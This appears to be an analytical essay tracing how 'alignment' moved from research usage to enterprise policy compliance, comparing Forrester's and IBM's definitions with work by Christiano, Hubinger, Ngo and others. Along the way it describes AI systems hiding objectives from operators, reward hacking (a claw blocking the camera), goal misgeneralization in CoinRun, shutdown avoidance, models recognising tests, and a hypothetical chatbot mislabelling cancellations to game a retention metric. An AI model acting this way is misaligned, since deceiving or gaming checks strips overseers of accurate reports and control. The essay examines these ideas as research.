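# How enterprise AI governance vendors came to use "alignment" for policy compliance, and what that leaves out

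## What "alignment" meant before governance vendors used it

AI alignment is the problem of giving an AI system goals that people would endorse, and getting it to act in ways they would endorse even when nobody is checking. Researchers adopted the word around 2014, mostly thinking of future machines far more capable than people. Companies that sell business software now often use it much more narrowly, to mean that an AI system's observed outputs and actions break none of a stated set of rules, which is policy compliance. A system can comply without being aligned. A chatbot might follow every rule its owner has written down, but that wouldn't show what it would do in a situation the rules don't cover.

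A *developer* is a company that trains a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the model, such as an insurer that answers its customers with it. A *governance vendor* sells software for inventorying, approving, monitoring or restricting an organisation's use of AI. That software often includes *guardrails*, which sit outside a model, check its inputs, outputs or actions, and can block or change them. Guardrails don't change the model itself. For example, a filter that removes insults from a chatbot's replies doesn't change the chatbot's tendency to produce them.

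### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned"

In 1960, long before the problem was called alignment, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) traces the field back to that passage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on the problem for years, called it "Friendly AI". In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Bensinger remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the term, but when another participant in the thread asked Russell at an event, he denied having coined it.

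Whoever coined the term, Russell was using it publicly that November, in a piece that called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Shen and colleagues also quote his view, from the same piece, that people would have to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate among humans. So at least one of the first people to use the word did not reserve it for superintelligence.

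The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), reserved "aligned" for a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human systems to have reasons to deceive their operators by default, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. They therefore did not consider it enough for a system to be one that "merely seems to meet the challenges"; its designers also need a theoretical understanding of why they may trust it.

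Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone checking only the output would have seen the oscillation they wanted. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution, and Soares and Fallenstein expected far more intelligent machines to find even stranger ones.

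The noun phrase "AI alignment" appeared slightly later than the adjective "aligned". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace its first uses to around 2016, in writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the researcher Paul Christiano, and Taylor and colleagues (2016). Taylor and colleagues set out eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, some about giving a system the right objective and others about limiting the damage from a wrong one. By then MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for alignment with the interests of a system's operators, which already differed from "beneficial". According to a timeline in the forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term took off in 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum used it in their names. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020.

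### How "aligned" came to describe a product

Many researchers still quote the definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which says that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers call this intent alignment. Under this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Better information would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. The definition concerns motives, and Christiano admitted that it was "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what a motive would be in an AI system.

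Christiano also excluded containment from alignment. Locking an AI in a secure box is a way to cope with a system whose preferences differ from its operator's, whereas alignment was supposed to prevent that difference. A guardrail is a kind of box, so by Christiano's definition no number of guardrails makes a model aligned. MIRI did count boxing among the tools of alignment, so a vendor could find a precedent for guardrails in its research, though MIRI had a rather different kind of box in mind.

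Behaviour is easier to observe than motives. In the same year, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The change from "trying" to "behaving" looks small, and they also wanted agents to understand their users' intentions. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) cited this version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* when they applied the word "alignment" to models that OpenAI was selling. They were writing about InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by further training its large language model GPT-3. They wrote that models like GPT-3 can produce outputs that are "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user", and are therefore "not aligned with their users".

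OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank competing ones. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The company could now measure and improve people's ratings, so it could describe one version of a product as "more aligned" than another.

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the interface through which other businesses pay to use its models. The company called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. OpenAI researchers had already written about "aligned" models in this way in their 2021 paper on the code-writing model Codex. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment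 Problem"*, a newsletter from the business magazine Fortune, explained the term as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what humans want.

OpenAI's announcement also promised content filters and monitoring for misuse, which are effectively guardrails. But the company presented them as ways to make a deployed system safer, in addition to the model's training. In early 2022, "aligned" described the model and not yet the software around it.

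The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but bias didn't improve.

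These figures mostly measure how far a model's answers pleased a particular set of people, whom Ouyang and colleagues described openly. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions. Customers supplied the prompts, and a customer's interests can differ from those of its own users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform. They also conceded that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and they thought the models' greatest limitation might be that they mostly follow instructions even where this could do harm. When someone asked InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, which counts as a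 success in the plainest sense of "aligned with their users".

In a footnote in the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly train models further on human data, but do it to get good performance in their own use case, "rather than advancing the alignment of general-purpose ML models". So alignment differs from ordinary product tuning in its purpose, which a customer can't see, rather than in its technique.

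None of this makes OpenAI's use of the word dishonest. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on existing systems quickly showed them which methods worked, and that abstract work on imagined systems could not. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described InstructGPT as "quite far from fully aligned". It also praised the API as a research environment because it supplied tasks that customers would pay for, and reported that customers already preferred InstructGPT on average. This makes it easy to treat customer preference as the measure of alignment.

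### Three meanings and four questions

Jha and colleagues give the clearest account of what the word had come to mean. They point out that calling something aligned means little until the speaker says which thing has to match what. They find three broad answers in the research literature.

In the everyday sense, *task reliability*, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short. Jha and colleagues put InstructGPT in this category. Under *social judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends in the settings where people actually use it. A recommendation engine that maximises clicks as its designers wanted, and polarises its audience in the process, is reliable but not judicious. *Takeover avoidance* descends from MIRI's concern. In this sense, a system is misaligned if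 it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the fear is that a very capable system would hide its objective until people could no longer interfere.

Once organisations start buying and selling alignment, it becomes hard to avoid asking who sets the standard and what counts as evidence that a system meets it. The table gives Jha and colleagues' answers to their own two questions for each of their three meanings of alignment. This report adds the two new questions and a row for policy compliance.

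| Meaning | What has to match | What it has to match | Who sets the standard | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that someone can measure locally | The developer's intentions | The developer, with its raters and customers | Test scores and ratings |
| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its real setting | A moral or social standard from outside | People disagree: the public, affected groups and lawmakers all have a claim | Studies of effects across many people |
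| Takeover avoidance | The target that a very capable system optimises for | Any target that doesn't involve takeover | Hardly anyone disputes this standard | Reasons to expect good conduct beyond the tests |
| Policy compliance | Observed outputs and actions | A stated set of rules | Whoever writes the rules | The results of the checks |

Policy compliance is closest to task reliability, since both concern observable behaviour. Jha and colleagues' discussion helps show how they differ. Checking that a system does a particular job is fairly easy, but checking that it avoids everything its makers would dislike is much harder, because nobody can list all of that in advance. A rulebook is largely an attempt at such a list, made up of the failures its writers thought of.

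Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the three ideals can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts improves reliability and reduces the spread of misinformation. Someone chiefly worried about takeover might still object, because without specific countermeasures the same training could make the model more competent and so better at evading oversight. They present this as a conceptual argument and list the size of the effect as a question for future experiments. The weaker claim, that evidence for one kind of alignment needn't be evidence for another, doesn't depend on this argument.

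### A chatbot on the cancellation page

A broadband company might put a chatbot on its cancellation page. In this example, a developer trained the model, and the broadband company, as the deployer, has bought guardrails from a governance vendor to stop the chatbot swearing, asking for card numbers or offering discounts no manager has approved.

To assess task reliability, someone has to check whether the chatbot does its job, such as giving the right notice period and cancelling the contract when a customer has clearly asked. The deployer can get a useful measure by sampling a few hundred conversations and counting errors. But the result depends on what the job is. If the company has told the chatbot to keep as many customers as it can, a chatbot that wears people down until they give up on cancelling counts as reliable.

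Social judiciousness adds concern for the people the system deals with. Suppose the chatbot saves its best approved offers for customers who argue fluently. Older people and people writing in a second language then pay more for the same service. No single conversation looks wrong, and a manager has approved every offer. The pattern shows up only when somebody compares outcomes across groups of customers, which the company may have no particular wish to do.

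Takeover avoidance is a nearly absurd concern for a broadband chatbot, but the underlying question applies on a small scale. Suppose the company trains the chatbot further on a single number, the share of customers who stay. The training might produce a system that explains the contract well, or one that logs cancellation requests as "general enquiries" so that those customers count as kept. The two could look the same while supervisors are reading the transcripts. With a chatbot, this means some angry customers and perhaps a fine. The same situation with a far more capable agent, one with access to many systems and some grasp of when people are watching, is the problem Soares and Fallenstein described.

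The guardrails could have a clean log throughout. They may still be useful, and may well have stopped plenty of swearing. The deployer could also add a rule about mislabelled requests, and a check on the account database might then catch them, but somebody has to think of that rule first.

### Complaints from inside the field

The most thorough early complaint about the vagueness of "alignment" came from Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They borrowed the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It describes a word that everyone can rally behind because it has no fixed meaning, which lets groups with power supply one. Kirk and colleagues collected definitions that tied alignment to human standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations and goals, to several different kinds of preference, and in a few cases to preventing catastrophe.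 A team that trains a model has to be more specific, because it must tell its raters what to reward. They argue that the team then has to decide whose values the model should follow.

To make such choices visible, Kirk and colleagues sort training datasets by whether the team named specific traits or asked for something broad, such as "better" answers, and by whether it gave its raters one definition or let them apply their own. One of their examples closely resembles policy compliance. In work at Google, Thoppilan and colleagues named safety as a trait, wrote detailed guidelines for it, and derived its definition from Google's published AI Principles, so the raters' task was to apply the company's own standard. Kirk and colleagues consider a single prescribed definition reasonable for a team that wants to encode one set of beliefs, but they ask the team to acknowledge that it made that choice.

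Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), an essay in The Gradient, argues that alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic "often turns into product development in disguise". In Dai's view, training on human feedback is almost perfectly suited to making products that people will buy, and focus groups did something similar long before. It teaches a chatbot to sound good but leaves its underlying capabilities, which prompted the original fears about AI, much as they were. Dai observed that Anthropic's marketing pages were full of references to alignment and that the company's formula for alignment, "helpful, harmless and honest", was also its model's biggest selling point.

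Dai asked two chatbots to describe an Asian student and got two similar stereotypes, which is thin evidence about what lies beneath the surface. Dai also concedes that a method can sell products and reduce risk at the same time. But on the narrower point about incentives, the footnote from Ouyang and colleagues is awkward for OpenAI, because they acknowledge that the same technique is product tuning when the purpose is different.

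Much of the argument took place on LessWrong and its sister forums, where alignment researchers discuss one another's work. One long-time member recalled complaining when OpenAI began to call its models aligned, because this seemed bound to cause confusion. Others replied that Anthropic's researchers had used the word the same way by April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"* (Grietzer, 2024), which drew on Jha's earlier writing, counted six separate problems that people called "the Alignment Problem". According to Grietzer, many mainstream AI researchers treated progress on task reliability as alignment work, while people in the core AI risk community dismissed it as "safety-washed capabilities research", meaning ordinary product improvement under a safer-sounding name.

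Christiano may have been the person best placed to complain, since he wrote the 2018 definition, led OpenAI's alignment team for a time and co-authored the InstructGPT paper. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, written after ChatGPT came out, he still applied the word to existing systems, calling them misaligned whenever they did things their designers didn't want. But he worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make chatbots "extremely conservative and inoffensive", and that people who disliked the result would turn against alignment research altogether. He feared "a vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies". One commenter under the post already conflated the two, complaining that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*,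 agreed about the backlash but didn't accept that work on catastrophic risk is separate from work on present systems.

The corporate policies that worried Christiano belonged to AI developers. By the end of 2023, those developers had already given "alignment" most of the meaning that governance vendors would need. OpenAI had judged alignment by observed outputs and used the word to describe a product, and Google's researchers had used a company document as the standard for safety. The survey by Shen and colleagues covers both outer and inner alignment (roughly, whether the training objective is right and whether the model has adopted it), but it still introduces AI alignment as ensuring that systems "produce outputs that are in line with human values". The vendors' contribution came later and was smaller. They used the deployer's rules as the standard instead of the developer's, and they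 offered to check compliance from outside the model.

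## How Forrester and IBM rewrote research definitions for business readers

Forrester, which sells research and advice to business executives, started a project on AI alignment in 2023, probably that autumn. Its analyst Brian Hopkins announced the project in an undated blog post, *We're Launching Research On AI Alignment And Trust*. The post quotes a statement OpenAI published in July 2023, and a companion post by his colleague Brandon Purcell calls Anthropic "Amazon's recent partner", which fits the investment Amazon announced that September. Forrester sells neither AI models nor governance software, so this part of the word's history began with an adviser rather than a vendor.

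Hopkins started from a definition by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) had used it to introduce an argument about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work). Hopkins presented Ngo's definition as the one for society as a whole, then gave his own version "interpreted for business". Both definitions describe "the challenge of ensuring" something about AI, but they differ in almost every clause after that.

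| | Ngo and colleagues | Forrester's business version |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | "pursue goals" of the right kind | be "achieving its intended goals" |
| The standard | "human values or interests" | "organizational values" |
| What it should avoid | "unintended and undesirable goals" | acting in ways that are "unintended and harmful" |

Pursuing a goal is different from achieving it. A forecasting tool that predicts sales badly because it has too little data isn't achieving its intended goal, so it is misaligned under Hopkins's definition but just weak under Ngo's. The more important case is a system that has learned a bad goal but hasn't yet had occasion to act on it. Ngo's definition already counts that system as misaligned, but Hopkins's doesn't, because it covers only results and actions.

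Ngo and colleagues distinguished incompetence from wrong goals because making a system more competent usually fixes the first but can make the second more dangerous. A more competent system pursues a wrong goal more effectively.

The standard also changed, from human values to an organisation's values. Hopkins's definition still gives outsiders some protection, because the harm it covers can fall on a company's customers as well as the company. But it counts harm as misalignment only if the harm is unintended. The broadband chatbot that wears customers down on its owner's instructions is therefore aligned in the business sense, unless the company's own values forbid this.

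Hopkins also raised the research concerns in the same post, warning of "context-aware reward hacking", of intermediate goals that "may not even be known to designers", and of power seeking. Ngo and colleagues define reward hacking as gaining a high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the reward and what the designer wanted. In one of their examples, people tried to train a system to grab a ball with a claw, and rewarded it when it seemed to succeed. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked much like grabbing it. Ngo and colleagues expected more capable systems, with some knowledge of how people check their work, to exploit such mismatches only where nobody would notice.

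Power seeking includes acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Hopkins wrote that Forrester was already seeing signs of it, but the evidence at the time was thin. Ngo and colleagues mostly predicted it for future systems. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which language models' answers to questions about themselves expressed a desire to avoid shutdown, more strongly in larger models. Still, Hopkins took these dangers seriously enough to describe them to executives, a few paragraphs after giving them a definition that did not clearly cover hidden goals.

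### "Align by design"

In the companion post, Forrester's *Align AI By Design Or Risk Decline*, Purcell treated those dangers as more remote. He wrote that a "sci-fi tinged existential risk to humanity" might loom in the far distance, but the risk to the reader's business was already real. He introduced Align by Design, an approach for ensuring that AI systems "meet intended goals while adhering to company values, standards, and guidelines". The addition of standards and guidelines brought in policy compliance, since a company can write them down and check a system against them. Meeting intended goals is closer to what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, so Forrester's definition combines policy compliance with task reliability.

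Purcell took the idea from privacy by design, a framework for building the protection of personal data into a system from the start. Two of his six principles, that alignment should be proactive and that developers should embed it in the design, follow the privacy framework closely. The analogy is weaker for a trained model. Engineers decide what personal data a system collects and can leave a field off a form, but they don't directly specify the goals that a large model learns, so they may have no similar way to leave out a goal they don't want.

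The other principles are transparency, clearly written goals and guidelines, continuous monitoring for misalignment, and named people accountable for finding and fixing it. A governance vendor can sell software for much of that. One of Purcell's examples of good practice is almost pure policy compliance. Scott Zoldi's team at FICO, the credit-scoring company, recorded a model's requirements on a blockchain before building it, so that nobody could quietly change them, and threw the finished model away if it didn't meet them. Purcell called a model that failed the requirements "not aligned". But he also advised companies to ask activists, nonprofits and consumers what harm a system might do, and a company's existing rules may well not cover their objections.

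Forrester later revised the definition in Forrester's *Trusted AI Begins And Ends With Alignment*, which must date from after May 2024, because it mentions Google's AI search summaries telling people to put glue on pizza. "Goals" became "business goals". The word "ensures" disappeared, which is at least consistent, since Forrester now told its readers that misalignment is inevitable. The company's advice fell under people, technology and processes:

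- Departments should first agree among themselves on objectives and values, because teams with conflicting targets will build systems that conflict too.
- Technical teams should combine methods such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), additions to prompts and controls on what the model generates. Forrester warned that too many guardrails can make a model less effective.
- Companies should have a plan for repairing the damage ready before they release anything.

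This is sensible project management advice, and a company that followed it would probably have fewer embarrassing chatbots. Reward hacking and power seeking no longer appear by name, though there is still a general warning that the dangers will grow as AI gains "ability and agency", and a category for systems that learn the wrong goal. The examples of misalignment have also changed. Google's tool gave a stupid answer, but nothing suggests that it had learned a goal of getting people to eat glue. Christiano's 2018 definition concerns what a system is trying to do, so it wouldn't count that answer as misalignment.

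Forrester also called a threat facing many businesses "existential" in its notes for a podcast episode with Purcell. According to the notes, Purcell was usually the one who raised misalignment with business leaders, who were more used to talking about AI governance and responsible AI. On the podcast, he said that alignment includes governance but is ultimately about reaching business objectives, "more carrot than stick", and predicted that companies using his approach would see a quicker return on their AI investments.

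### A model that learned to run right

Forrester's later material also uses the terms "outer" and "inner" misalignment, a distinction first drawn in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Developers train a model by choosing something measurable, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, and adjusting the model until it scores well. The outer alignment problem is the possible gap between that objective and what the developers want.

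The inner problem arises if training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective. Training merely finds one that led to good scores in the situations it covered, and the inner alignment problem is the possible gap between this objective and the base objective. So there are two places where things can go wrong:

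*what the developers want → (outer) → what they train for → (inner) → what the model optimises for*

Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't searching for ways to do so. A log of a model's outputs therefore can't establish whether the model has an objective of its own, or what that objective is.

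In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed how a model can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

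The reward for touching the coin was correct, and the agent behaved correctly in training. But a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level would have given the same scores, so the scores could not show which goal the agent had learned to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

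In this case, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the fix depended on somebody suspecting that the agent was confusing "coin" with "right". Langosco and colleagues also needed further experiments to check that the agent was heading right and not, say, towards the wall.

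Strictly speaking, CoinRun may not be an inner alignment failure. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, and their definition doesn't require the agent to run an internal search. Many people use "inner alignment" more loosely for any case in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal.

### Forrester's three kinds and IBM's two stages

Forrester defines outer misalignment as what happens when data scientists use a proxy because they have no variable that perfectly represents their objective. This is close to the research definition and arguably clearer. A company that wants satisfied customers but trains a model on the number of calls closed has an outer alignment problem under either definition.

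Forrester defines inner misalignment as a divergence between the subgoals a system learns in training and its "overall intended goal". Hubinger and colleagues compared what the model learned with what its developers trained it for. Forrester compares it with what the company intended, which merges inner and outer misalignment. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers but trains a system to close calls, and the system learns to do that. In the research sense, outer alignment failed and inner alignment succeeded, but by Forrester's definition both failed. The podcast notes are looser still. They first described a system that learns an extra objective "over time", as if the system drifted, though the notes for Forrester's later run of the same episode dropped those words.

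Forrester then added a third kind, user misalignment, in which "bad actors" deliberately pull a system away from its objectives. Researchers usually call this misuse or an adversarial attack, and Shen and colleagues cover it in a separate chapter from outer and inner alignment. A business would understandably want it on the list. Guardrails also suit it better than the other kinds, because there is a hostile input to detect.

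IBM changed the terms more drastically. The company sells Granite AI models and governance software, watsonx.governance, which it advertises at the foot of its explanatory articles. One of these articles, *What is LLM alignment?*, by the staff writer Dave Bergmann, dates from late 2025 or after. It sorts alignment methods for large language models mainly by when in training developers apply them. Training has two broad stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and fine-tuning, which shapes how it responds. In IBM's account, outer alignment methods fine-tune a model after pretraining, and inner alignment methods put human values into the pretraining itself.

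A third heading covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Shen and colleagues had used the same three headings in 2023, with the research definitions. They discussed training on human feedback under outer alignment because it turns human preferences into a training objective. This training also happens during fine-tuning, so a hurried writer could easily conclude that "outer" means "fine-tuning", but it is only a guess that IBM's version came about this way.

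A real failure shows how much the three schemes differ. Ngo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's InstructGPT competently answered questions its developers never meant it to answer, including how to commit crimes.

| Scheme | What it asks about the failure | How it would classify InstructGPT's answers about crime |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, read loosely | Did the training objective go wrong, or did the model learn something else? | Outer, if the contractors' ratings rewarded such answers. Inner, if they didn't and the model learned "be informative" anyway |
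| Forrester | Was the proxy bad, did the system learn a stray goal, or did a user attack it? | User misalignment, if someone asked with bad intent |
| IBM | At which stage should a developer step in? | Either: fine-tune the model to refuse (outer), or change its pretraining text (inner) |

Shah and colleagues conjectured that InstructGPT had learned the wrong goal, a claim Ngo and colleagues call speculative. Whether it is true matters to a developer, because better ratings would fix a bad objective but might do little about a model that has learned the wrong goal from a good one. Forrester's label focuses on the person typing, which is useful to a security team. IBM's scheme sorts remedies without identifying the cause of the failure.

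The change in IBM's terms also affects where readers expect danger to come from. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, rated three ways inner alignment could fail catastrophically. At the beginning of 2024, he put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model at 5–10%, and he has since lowered it to 1–5%. He had given 20–25% to long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results in the world over long periods, such as running a business profitably, and he still considers this the most worrying route. Such training comes after pretraining, so a reader of IBM's page would look for the inner problem at the stage where Hubinger thinks it least likely to arise.

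These are one researcher's estimates, and pretraining data does seem to matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data improves a model's alignment and complements later training, with only a marginal loss of general ability. IBM may well be right to recommend work at that stage, but researchers use "inner alignment" to mean something else.

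### "Enterprise-safe data" and the filtering result

IBM concedes that inner alignment, as it defines the term, is hard because developers must inspect an enormous amount of text and then train on less of it. But IBM says it is "demonstrably possible" because its Granite models "are trained entirely on enterprise-safe data". The same page later describes an experiment in which training only on safe data made a model less safe.

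That experiment comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different versions of a large collection of web text. Automated classifiers scored each text from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). IBM writes that the researchers labelled the initial examples by hand, but Maini and colleagues describe labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The researchers then sent each model harmful requests from standard safety tests and counted how often it complied.

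| What the model learned from | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of texts scoring 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on texts scoring 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus "moral education" articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and a search that avoids them | about 8.3% |

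Filtering alone raised the success rate by five percentage points. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The later steps fit this explanation. Another AI model rewrote the moderately harmful texts to add context. For example, a bare caption on a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what had happened. The worst texts became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a request and explains why. For the moral education data, a model turned such dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

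For the last step, Maini and colleagues scattered a warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining, at about 5% of positions. When the finished model wrote an answer, their software looked one step ahead, estimated how likely the tag was to come next in each candidate continuation, and discarded the half where it was most likely. The final drop, from 20.0% to about 8.3%, therefore depends partly on a check that runs while the model is writing, not only on cleaner training data.

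All of these figures come from models that had been further trained on harmless school mathematics problems. Before that training, both the ordinary model and the safety-pretrained models had gone through the usual safety fine-tuning and complied with almost no harmful requests. The mathematics training nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's compliance rate and barely changed the others'. IBM reports this fairly. It matters to buyers because companies often fine-tune the models they buy, and a safety test on delivery would not have shown any difference between the models.

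All this damages IBM's claim about Granite less than it first seems. Read charitably, IBM claimed only that a developer can restrict its data and still get a useful model. The experiment did not test Granite, and Maini and colleagues removed everything with a score above 0, which may be much stricter than IBM's filter. But under the heading of inner alignment, a reader will naturally take "enterprise-safe data" as evidence of an aligned model, and the study on the same page is evidence against that inference.

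IBM's explainer doesn't define "enterprise-safe." According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company removed hate speech, profanity, bias and pirated material from Granite's training data, and avoided copyrighted content and sites hosted outside the United States and the European Union. IBM also protects customers against copyright claims over what its models produce. Some of these measures are meant to limit harmful output, and others are meant to limit legal risk. Both are good reasons to buy a model, but neither shows what goals the model learned.

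IBM uses alignment training as well as clean data. IBM Research describes alignment as a stage after pretraining in which Granite learns to deal with people and carry out particular tasks. The company has about 80 policies on sensitive topics, and its researchers generate example questions and answers for each one to teach the model how to respond. They have also built a prototype for tuning a model to a customer's own rulebook. *Granite trust, safety and security* tells buyers that the models are "aligned according to a safety policy". IBM also offers separate guardrail models to check prompts and responses. Under the definitions in IBM's explainer, the training on policies is outer alignment, which the explainer calls "just a thin layer of censorship".

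*What is AI alignment?*, an apparently older IBM article by Jonker and Gomstyn, avoids the problem by leaving out the distinction between inner and outer alignment. It describes alignment as encoding human values and goals into models, often during fine-tuning, and covers reward hacking and existential risk quite competently. It then lists AI governance among the ways to achieve alignment, saying that "automated monitoring, audit trails and performance alerts" can help organisations ensure that their AI tools "are aligned with their values and goals". An audit trail can show that a tool departed from those values, but it doesn't encode them into the model, so it doesn't achieve alignment as the article defines it.

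Even the best result in *Safety Pretraining* is a count of outputs. The drop from 25.1% to 20.0% after moral education may mean that the model "begins to internalize principles", as Maini and colleagues suggest, but a model that had only become better at recognising dangerous topics could produce the same drop.

### Researchers don't agree on the terms either

IBM and Forrester have a decent defence because researchers have never settled what inner and outer alignment mean. A year after the original paper, its lead author, Hubinger, wrote in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) that he saw "a lot of confusion" and proposed narrower definitions. Inner alignment would apply only to models that search internally, and the broader problem of skills carrying over to new situations while goals don't would be called objective robustness. One commenter noticed that two of the new definitions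 referred to each other, and Hubinger reworded one. Another welcomed the clarity but usually used the terms differently.

By 2025, Hubinger was describing outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can trust them in situations they can't check. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still treated the 2019 definitions of outer and inner alignment as standard, but replaced the programmers' intended goal with "human values". This substitution matters because what programmers intend can differ from what other people value.

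Other researchers would rather drop the split between inner and outer alignment. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner argues that it turns one hard problem into two harder ones. He says it leads people to look for an objective that a clever system could safely pursue to the limit, and then try to make the system care about exactly that objective. Turner thinks the first task is probably harder than alignment itself, and unnecessary, because a training objective is a tool for shaping a model and needn't fully state what anyone wants. Shen and colleagues organised their survey around the distinction but advised against treating it as a strict either-or.

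Business readers also need definitions they can use. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't inspect the model's internal workings to look for a mesa-objective. But it can ask whether a proxy matches its real aim, and Forrester's definition of outer misalignment raises that question.

Researchers define inner alignment in different ways, so it would be unfair to accuse Forrester or IBM of distorting a settled term. But the researchers' definitions all concern whether a model that behaves well where people have checked will also behave well where they haven't. Forrester's definition keeps some of this concern, since a learned subgoal could stay hidden for a while. IBM's loses it, because a developer could filter, rewrite and supplement every document in the pretraining data without asking how the model will behave where nobody has checked.

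A business reader can understand the question. Suppose an insurer has trained a model to approve honest claims, and the honest claims in its old files nearly always had tidy paperwork. To check whether the model learned to look for tidy paperwork instead of honesty, the insurer can test it on frauds with perfect paperwork and honest claims with missing pages, the equivalent of moving the coin. The test works only if someone guesses what the model might have confused with honesty. It would work less well on a system that could recognise a test, and Hubinger saw signs in 2025 that models were getting better at that.

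## IBM's Alignment Studio and the company rulebook

In March 2024, *Alignment Studio*, a paper by Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues at IBM Research, described a way to train a language model on a deployer's own rulebook. The system starts from a policy document, which could be a law, an industry standard or a corporate guideline, and trains a model to follow it. Google had already used its AI Principles as a standard for its own model. Alignment Studio would let the company that deploys a model do the same with its own document.

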